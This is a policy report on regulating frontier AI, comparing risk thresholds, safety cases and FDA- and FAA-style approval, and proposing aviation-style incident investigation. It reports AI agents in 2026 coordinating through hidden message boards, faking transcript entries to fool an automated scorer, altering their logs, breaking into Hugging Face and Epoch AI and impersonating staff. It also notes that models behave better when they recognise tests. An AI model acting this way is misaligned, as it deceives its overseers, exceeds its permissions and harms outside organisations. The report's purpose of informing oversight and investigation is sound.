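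This is a strong objection to enforcing a limit but a weaker one to Price's rule, which is about when to take a danger seriously. Not knowing a probability is different from knowing that it is low. Suppose an expert is 90% sure of an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion, but thinks that if the argument is wrong the risk could be 1%. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

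Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. To bring the total down to one in 10 million, the expert would need to be 99.999% sure of the argument, and nobody has grounds for such confidence about future AI. The rule therefore justifies research and precautions, but regulators can't use it to decide which models to ban. It also needs a test of plausibility, or anyone could demand attention by inventing a bad enough disaster. Price's test is to listen to people with relevant expertise.

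### The limits in use in 2026

In most dangerous industries, a government agency decides how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that their products meet the standard. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that nuclear energy, aviation, medicines and food were regulated this way, while AI companies mostly governed themselves.

Rules for AI developers have since added duties but no maximum probability of harm. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks, but the law sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define their own levels of risk and explain which they accept.

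Developers mainly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates models as "High" or "Critical" in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Companies can test abilities more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But a capability threshold is like a rule that requires heavier aircraft to carry more safety equipment but doesn't limit how often they may crash. It shows when a company should add safeguards, without establishing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

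### Can safety cases fill the gap?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators use safety cases in several industries, including nuclear power. The developer has to explain why the system is safe, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in the explanation.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how an AI developer could write a safety case. The developer would list the outcomes to prevent, such as a model copying itself out of the company's servers, and then show that each is unlikely. For a weak model, the developer could argue that it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. For a stronger model, the developer could argue that safeguards would stop it, or that it behaves well even when it could do harm. Eventually people might have to rely on the judgement of other AI systems that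 had earned their trust.

The argument that a model is unable to cause harm is the easiest to test, but a new model can overturn it, as GPT-6 Astra did by breaking into the Zero Energy network. The argument that a model will behave well lasts longer but is harder to support. Clymer and colleagues warn that a model may meet rare inputs that the testers never tried, or conditions unlike those of the tests. They rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

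One proposal gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during one period of use, and recommends lower limits for worse outcomes. A catastrophe here might mean thousands of deaths. Even a 0.1% limit would allow a large total risk. If ten developers each released three models a year, and every model carried a 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 26%.

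A safety case can also give false reassurance. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case should have identified the danger, but an official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also commission a "risk case", in which someone else sets out the best argument that the system is dangerous. That person would need access to a frontier model and enough time to test it before release.

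## Would approval before release work for AI as it does for medicines and aircraft?

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a drug or an aircraft until a regulator has accepted its test results. Hinton and Amodei both want something similar for frontier models, though Amodei's company has proposed a looser system than his comparison with aircraft suggests.

### How a drug reaches patients

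A company with a promising molecule usually tests it first on cells and animals. If the drug looks safe enough, the company asks the FDA for permission to give it to people, and may start if the agency does not object within 30 days. The company then runs three phases of trials.

| Phase | Typical participants | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, usually healthy | Find a dose that people can tolerate |
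| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | See whether the drug seems to work, and look for common side effects |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Compare the drug with a dummy pill or an existing treatment |

By the FDA's rough figures, about 70% of drugs in phase 1 clinical trials go on to phase 2, a third of those reach phase 3, and 25% to 30% of those go further. So only about 6 in 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases.

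A drug company sends the FDA the trial results, details of how it makes the drug and a proposed label. Reviewers can reanalyse the data, inspect the factory or ask for another trial. Amodei says drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through this process.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it affects one in 10,000, that chance falls to about 25%. The FDA therefore keeps collecting reports from doctors after approval, and it can change the label, order further studies or have the drug withdrawn.

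In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and his colleague Carson Ezell cite a review that shows how this later stage can falter. The makers of drugs approved in 2008 had committed to 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. Companies have a much stronger reason to finish a trial before approval, when sales depend on it, than afterwards.

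### How an aircraft design is certified

An aircraft maker applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which covers a design rather than a single aircraft. The company and the FAA first agree which safety rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for any feature the existing rules do not cover. They then agree how the company will prove that the design meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory work or test flights.

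In one test, engineers load the wings to one and a half times the greatest force they expect in service. In another, volunteers have to evacuate a full cabin within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. When the FAA is satisfied, it issues the type certificate. The factory has to show that it can build the design correctly to get a separate approval, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order every operator to correct it or stop flying.

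When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft design, it can apply to amend the existing certificate. The FAA then focuses on the changes, which saves both sides from repeating years of work.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing used this route for the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by tilting part of the tail.

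The FAA does not have enough staff to check every detail of an airliner, so it lets some of the maker's employees do some of the checking for it. According to the US transport department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016. The employees who did this work were responsible to the FAA for their findings, but Boeing paid them. In a company survey that year, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

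Originally, MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. After test flights, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated, but key FAA engineers did not know about the change. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided how much training crews would need. Boeing had money at stake because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

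In October 2018 a MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. In December FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing corrected the fault. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 another MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, and the FAA kept it on the ground for 20 months.

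The Boeing 737 MAX was a familiar kind of aircraft, and the FAA had been certifying airliners for decades. Even so, FAA engineers approved a flight-control system whose final version some of them had never seen, because they depended on Boeing to tell them what had changed. An AI regulator would depend on developers even more, at least at first, because few people outside the leading companies know how those companies train their models.

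### Where a frontier model fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto a product. Companies test more than they otherwise would because they expect the regulator to demand more evidence than they would demand of themselves. They also behave well because they will need approval for later products. These incentives could also work on AI companies, which release new models every few months. But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI yet meets the conditions that make approval workable for drugs.

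One condition for approval before release to work is a clearly defined product. Every patient who takes a drug gets the same molecule. But a developer can change an AI model's behaviour with a little more training, and a customer can change what it can do by connecting it to a web browser or a bank account. A regulator would have to decide how large a change requires a new application. If small changes were exempt, one could introduce a serious fault, as Waymo's August 2025 update did. If every change needed approval, a company that found a dangerous fault would have to wait for permission to fix it.

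Evidence is also harder to combine when it is unclear what counts as the product. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. Reports about a chatbot may concern different versions with different instructions and tools, so a regulator would have trouble telling whether ten complaints described the same fault.

Businesses that use a model, such as hospitals or software companies, may create new risks by removing a safeguard or putting the model to a use that its developer never tested. Yet they usually know less about the model than the developer does, so they are poorly placed to test it. Licensed doctors and pharmacists control how patients use an approved drug, but no comparable profession controls how people use a model.

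Carpenter and Ezell give most weight to the difficulty of testing for poorly defined harms. Toxicologists know that many drugs damage the liver, how to measure the damage and how it usually progresses. With AI, a regulator may be able to name a danger, such as help with a biological weapon, but have no sound way to estimate its probability. There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of. Developers look for these through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly try what they can imagine. The stress tests that American regulators ran on the big mortgage companies before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar weakness, because they did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

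The two researchers want any exercise in imagining a disaster to consider how people would respond to it as well as how it might begin. They do not conclude that governments should act on the worst disaster anyone can imagine, which could let a regulator refuse every model.

Approval before release would also depend on the regulator's capacity. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and they see hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, had about 30 staff in May 2026. It had received $30 million since 2024, according to a think tank close to the Trump administration quoted in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. The think tank wanted Congress to give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year. CAISI had nevertheless completed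 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, under voluntary agreements with the companies.

The harm from an AI model may spread beyond the people who use it. If the FDA rejects a dangerous painkiller, Americans are largely safe from it even if another country approves it. But if an American regulator rejected a model that was good at hacking, an attacker abroad could still use a similar foreign model against an American hospital. Someone could also steal the rejected model's weights and run it, a danger that a rejected drug sitting on a shelf doesn't pose. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that countries would need to agree on minimum rules for AI far more than they do for medicines.

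### What AI regulators could still borrow

Carpenter and Ezell still consider approval possible for AI. A 1906 law let the government act against a bad drug only after it was on sale, and the present approval system dates from 1962. In between, pharmacologists and statisticians worked out how to run informative trials, and the FDA required more of drug makers as the science advanced. AI regulators could similarly begin with registration and incident reports, learn which measurements predict harm, and add the power to block a release once they had reliable tests.

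The history of drug regulation also offers some reassurance about international competition. European countries long had looser rules than the United States, but Europe tightened its rules rather than America relaxing its own to keep its drug industry.

However, gradual reform works only if a country can survive the mistakes it learns from. The United States was able to pass stricter drug laws after the elixir and thalidomide disasters. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI risks might cause irreversible harm, and they see this as a reason to consider stricter rules from the start.

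### A product that can recognise a test

In most large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the real drug, because their expectations could affect the results. Being tested doesn't change how the drug itself acts, so it affects the liver in the same way during a trial as it does a year later.

A language model may find clues that it is being tested, such as an overly neat scenario or a company with an obviously invented name. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported that leading models can often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, and that some write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In some experiments, models behaved better when they seemed to believe this. That doesn't prove an intention to deceive, since a model may have learned in training to be cautious in contrived dilemmas. Either way, the test results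 would overstate how well the model behaves in ordinary use.

Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then

failure rate in tests = failure rate in use × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model fails in one real task in 1,000 but behaves well in the 90% of tests it recognises, the testers will see one failure in 10,000 tests. They could correct for this if they knew the share it recognised, but a model doesn't always write down that it has recognised a test. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal the fault.

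Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work. They can study the calculations inside the model for signs that it has noticed a test. They can also compare its behaviour before and after release, as the researchers who caught Volkswagen did when they measured exhaust on the road. This last check is the most direct, but it comes too late to inform the approval decision.

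This weakness affects some tests more than others. A model that breaks into a test network can clearly do so, whether or not it treated the network as real, but a refusal to break in is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Tests before release are therefore better at proving that a model is dangerous than at providing the proof of safety that an approval system needs.

### The American debate in 2026

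American officials began to discuss approval seriously after Anthropic revealed in April what Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security. In early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see models before release without having the power to block them. The same week, Hassett made his comparison with the FDA's approval of drugs.

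The officials who opposed a veto prevailed. In May, Trump called off the signing of one draft order hours beforehand because of concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China. He signed another on 2 June. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the new version cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30 and added a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Companies may choose to give the government early access to a model. Security agencies use classified tests to decide which models qualify, but the developer still decides when to release. The law firm WilmerHale stresses in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the order contains neither compulsory safety tests nor a veto.

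Amodei published his essay later in June and called the order a step in the right direction. He wants compulsory tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tester found unacceptable risks, the government could block the model or reverse its release.

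The detailed proposal, which Anthropic (2026) published at the same time, would apply only to large developers. A company would have to meet both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These companies would publish test results when they released a significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to start using independent evaluators, who would see the full risk report, question the company and publish their own assessment. To keep companies from shopping around for lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests that the government rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and that a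 common fund pay them. Evaluators would then face less of the pressure that Boeing's checkers felt, because the company under review would neither choose them nor pay them directly.

Anthropic's proposal is looser than aircraft certification. The FAA must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, whereas developers would not need a certificate for each model before releasing it. An agency would look for specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk, and could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or limits on a model already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options and says lawmakers could begin with something lighter. The proposal would meet Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation only if the law required developers to wait for the agency's decision before releasing a model.

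Also in June, the government showed that it could take a model out of use without a new law. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that users had got past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026).

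The administration completed the rules for its voluntary reviews in August but did not publish them. People briefed on them told Axios that the rules cover closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but don't clearly define either (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). Open-weight models are exempt. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

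Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, discussed a bill that would go further. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also override state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

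Hinton made his proposal on a podcast a week later. He said that a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which takes around a billion dollars of work, and that AI should face at least that much scrutiny. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) also reports his guess that only a year or two remains before the situation becomes much worse. He had just attended a closed briefing for senators where the idea came up, and it made him slightly more optimistic. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), Hinton does not want to stop AI because he considers it too valuable to science, medicine and education.

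The United States still has no law requiring federal approval before a frontier model is released. But the voluntary system may not be fully voluntary in practice, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it "de facto" licensing. CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now need the government's agreement on which partners get early access to their most powerful models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases (The Next Web, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

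Just Security's article argues for making the reviews compulsory in cybersecurity first, where tests are most objective because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. A voluntary system can't bind a reckless developer, or one that changes its mind. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, although a test of hacking ability doesn't show whether a developer's safeguards will keep that ability from attackers. Compulsory reviews for other dangers would have to wait for better tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the same gap in a rival proposal from OpenAI, which went into far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure risk.

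### The cost of delay

Critics of the FDA have long argued that people die because it keeps good drugs from patients. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Others replied that the number had started to fall before the law passed. Amodei shares part of the critics' concern. He wants the FDA to approve drugs faster because he expects AI to produce many more good ones, but he also calls for stricter rules on AI.

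A seven-year review would make no sense for a model that its developer expects to replace within months. A short one might, if the danger is large enough. Counting only deaths, a delay is worthwhile when

fall in the chance of catastrophe × deaths in the catastrophe > lives the model would save each month × months of delay

Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a month. A three-month review would then lead to 30,000 deaths that the model would have prevented. If the model could also cause a catastrophe that killed 100 million people, the review would have to cut the chance of that catastrophe by more than 3 in 10,000 to save lives overall. If the worst possible accident would kill 1,000 people, the delay would always cause more deaths than the review prevented. People therefore have good reason to accept or oppose long reviews depending on whether they think AI could cause a civilisational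 catastrophe. Neither side can measure how much a review would lower the chance of one.

If a Chinese company released an equally dangerous model during the delay, Americans would lose the benefits without avoiding the danger. A delay does less harm if defenders get early access. The June order lets the government share a model with "trusted partners" during the review, so that hospitals and banks, for example, could fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tool.

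### Large companies and political power

Only a rich company could afford a billion-dollar approval process, so requiring approval might protect the current leaders from competitors. Anthropic's thresholds partly address this by exempting smaller companies. The exemption could become a loophole, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Anthropic concedes this and suggests a threshold based on abilities may eventually be necessary.

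The secrecy of the current system gives large companies a different advantage. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they have read rules that most of their smaller rivals have not. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Publishing most of the rules would remove this advantage, though the government might reasonably keep some tests secret so that developers could not train models to pass them.

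Any approval system that works may involve some concentration of the industry in a few companies. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval is easier to enforce when an industry has few companies, because a regulator can watch all of them. A government that wanted many small developers would therefore find it harder to know what each was building.

A government with the power to block models could also use it to punish a company it disliked or help one it favoured. Amodei wants protection against this, and Anthropic describes several possible safeguards. The agency might have to sue rather than act on its own authority, and could base its case only on listed violations. It would have to treat models with equivalent abilities alike, and a developer could ask a court for a quick review. But a court case could last longer than a model's commercial life, so Anthropic would let the agency impose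 temporary restrictions when a catastrophe seemed imminent.

Officials could abuse their authority even without a formal power to approve releases. The government issued its June order to Anthropic just after disclaiming any licensing system. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would protect developers better than letting officials improvise.

### Is release too late?

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, objects that approval at release comes too late if the danger lies in developing a model or using it inside the company. An untested airliner in a hangar can't hurt anyone outside it, but a frontier model may spend months writing its developer's software before release. During that time, it could copy itself elsewhere or someone could steal its weights.

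Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that two AI researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, say companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they run internally. A coalition of advocacy groups, including ARI (2026) and Consumer Reports, raised the same problem in a September letter to Senate leaders. The letter refers to loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models and calls for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models, both before companies use them internally and before they release them.

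Drug regulation is a better precedent for AI than the usual comparison suggests, because the FDA regulates testing as well as sale. A company needs its permission before giving a drug to the first volunteer, and each phase exposes more people only after the previous one has gone well enough. An AI regulator could similarly require separate approvals before a very large training run, before employees give the model access to important systems, and before release. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of approval before training but leave open whether governments should require it.

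Existing proposals only partly cover these earlier stages. Anthropic's proposal would require companies to report on internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones they sell, and to protect all their model weights from theft, but not to seek approval before using such a model themselves. Under the voluntary rules Axios described, employees would have only limited access to a model during the 30-day review, but they might have been using it for months before the review began.

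Earlier checks would also be harder to enforce, because a company can easily use a model in secret but can't secretly sell one to millions of people. The most visible sign would be training, which needs so much computing power that data centre owners could notice and report it. Such reporting would work less well for a company that owned its data centres, and it would not reveal what the company did with the model after training. To learn that, a regulator would need inspectors inside the company or employees willing to report what they saw.

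## Would accident reporting and investigation work for AI as in aviation?

The whole aviation industry can learn from one airline's failure because employees report what they saw, investigators have a legal right to examine company records, planes carry flight recorders, and airlines share data. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had few of these advantages.

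### How aviation learns from failures

Airliners carry recorders, built to survive a crash, that store measurements such as speed and height, and the sounds in the cockpit. Their value became clear after a Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed at Colorado Springs in March 1991, killing 25 people. Its recorder stored only five kinds of measurement, not including the rudder's position, and investigators could not find the cause. In September 1994 another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132. In June 1996 a third rolled unexpectedly near Richmond, Virginia, but its pilots landed safely and could describe what had happened. In 1999 investigators concluded that a jammed valve had probably moved the Pittsburgh aircraft's rudder the wrong way. Boeing redesigned the rudder controls, and the FAA made airlines record many more measurements.

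The investigators came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been independent of the FAA's parent department since 1975 and can therefore criticise the regulator. It can demand evidence but can only recommend changes. It investigates to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and people suing for damages may not use its reports as evidence. The second 737 MAX crash showed that finding a cause does not guarantee a prompt correction.

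Pilots also report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme, then handed it to NASA in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before it passes on the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

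Near misses are useful because they are more common than crashes. If one dangerous event in 100 ends in a crash, an industry that has had two crashes has had about 200 chances to notice the problem. Since 2007, competing American airlines have pooled flight data and staff reports through a non-profit organisation so they can spot hazards that each airline has met only once or twice.

Nobody knows how many lives each part of aviation's reporting and investigation system has saved, because airlines adopted them alongside better aircraft and training. The FAA says the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits new aircraft, new rules and a joint programme in which airlines, manufacturers and regulators studied safety data. The 737 rudder case is better evidence for recorders and investigation, because each step from the data to the correction is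 documented. The evidence for confidential reporting is weaker, since voluntary reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off. It ran tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been working on impossible tasks and were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

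Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

A technical report that OpenAI published in August describes several warnings before agents broke into Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut it down, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand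 how much the agents were communicating. The break-in happened four days later. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of these signs could have led it to respond earlier.

The aircraft maker Gulfstream once made a similar mistake. In April 2011 one of its G650 business jets crashed on a test flight in New Mexico, killing all four people aboard. The NTSB found that G650s had rolled unexpectedly on two earlier test flights and that Gulfstream had not investigated those events properly. The NTSB could publish this criticism because it decided for itself what to examine.

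The outside investigators at OpenAI had no such freedom. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and took no payment. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI in advance. None covered the earlier incidents in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They praised the staff's cooperation and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so their account of what the agents did is well supported, but it can't establish whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner.

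### What California and the EU required

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the four reportable categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies only if an event meets all of these conditions:

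- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The event demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Jonathan Snow, an official in the emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Nobody had been hurt, so only the fourth category could apply. Sixteen days after the hearing, Wijk and colleagues reported that over 7% of the transcripts they studied contained entries that agents had deliberately faked. This strengthens the case for deception, but the agents seem to have been trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Officials would also have to decide whether the event showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

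Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report before they can answer such questions. Even a mandatory report needs to include little more than the date and a short summary.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. However, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the EU rules did not require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely with one another.

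Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the breach was reportable but future incidents may not be. The act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (in French).

The EU can at least ask companies further questions. Its AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office considered the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies.

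California's attorney general sued OpenAI under a different law on 16 November, for unfair and unlawful business practices, and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also alleges that OpenAI officials told the state that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

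A lawsuit can force a company to produce evidence, but the one against OpenAI also gives other developers a reason to disclose less, because its allegations include a number that OpenAI gave the state. In aviation, the NTSB leaves blame to the courts and its reports can't be used in damages cases, which reduces this problem.

### Disclosure without a duty

In November 2026, two small organisations disclosed an incident that had harmed nobody, although no regulator required them to. The previous month Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI models, had given agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of the research group Epoch AI, tried to break into it and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they twice identified the copy and returned to the real site.

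Each organisation published its own account. Trajectory described its mistakes in detail, including a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch AI proposed that testers get informed consent from anyone whose systems they may affect, monitor agents during a test, and report fully afterwards. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, thinks each side was candid because it knew the other would publish.

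That pressure exists only when an outsider notices the incident. Hugging Face had already announced its breach when OpenAI came forward, but no outsider could have reported the messages that agents exchanged inside OpenAI in May. Voluntary disclosure is therefore least reliable for near misses inside a company, which could give the earliest warning. Neely also acknowledges that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

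### GovAI's proposals

GovAI made seven proposals in September 2026, and each has a rough equivalent in aviation.

| Aviation | GovAI's proposal for AI | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight recorders | Specify which data developers must preserve | No common standard |
| Registration marks on aircraft | Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face could not identify its attacker |
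| Independent accident investigators | Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Developers decide whom to invite |
| Investigation of test-flight crashes | Cover training, testing and internal use | Patchy coverage |
| Near-miss reports | Make reporting compulsory | No agreed definition |
| Protection for those who report | Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | The EU does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing |
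| Safety recommendations, FAA orders and pooled data | Require plans to correct failures, check them and share the lessons | A limited agreement between some developers |

The proposal would make reporting near misses compulsory, whereas NASA's scheme is voluntary. Compulsory reporting makes sense for AI because a near miss in a company's own tests may have no outside witnesses. A pilot who reports a mistake was also endangered by it, but a company might report a serious failure mainly to avoid a penalty. Any legal protection for companies that report would therefore need exclusions like NASA's, and should lapse if the company does not correct the fault.

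The closest AI equivalent to aviation's shared data is an agreement between developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the companies use the agreement. AI companies would also have to agree on what to count before they could compare data, whereas airlines can compare the same measurements from the same type of aircraft.

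### What AI still lacks

The FAA counts two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other as a near mid-air collision, but AI has no such measure. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not, and note that there is no consensus on what counts as an AI incident. Under their definition, every forbidden action that a sandbox blocks might count as a near miss, or none might, depending on what "could have" means. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking instead whether an event would change people's understanding of the risk, for example because it was unexpected or exposed a failed safeguard. The messages in May would probably have qualified on both grounds.

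Unreliable records are another weakness. A pilot cannot rewrite the flight data after a mistake, but OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own logs. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were also missing small pieces. OpenAI told the researchers that a reset on 6 July had erased the earlier message board, although it wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage. An AI flight recorder would have to store its data where agents could not reach it.

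The investigators also had more records than they could read. They had about 1.2 million message-board entries and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any.

Independent investigators would need the power to choose their own questions, see the developer's internal records and publish without its consent. They would still need the developer's help. The NTSB lets manufacturers' engineers take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft best, but it keeps control of the findings.

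Tracing a model's behaviour to its cause may be the hardest part of an investigation. After the Comet crashes, engineers could test another cabin and see the metal crack. OpenAI had shut down the main model involved in the attack, so Wijk and colleagues could not run it, and their remit did not cover the origin of its behaviour in training. OpenAI's review found that cheating had increased during the training runs. In one case an agent copied a hidden answer, and the training process rewarded it. Rewarded cheating is a plausible cause of the model's behaviour, but the outside investigators did not check it.

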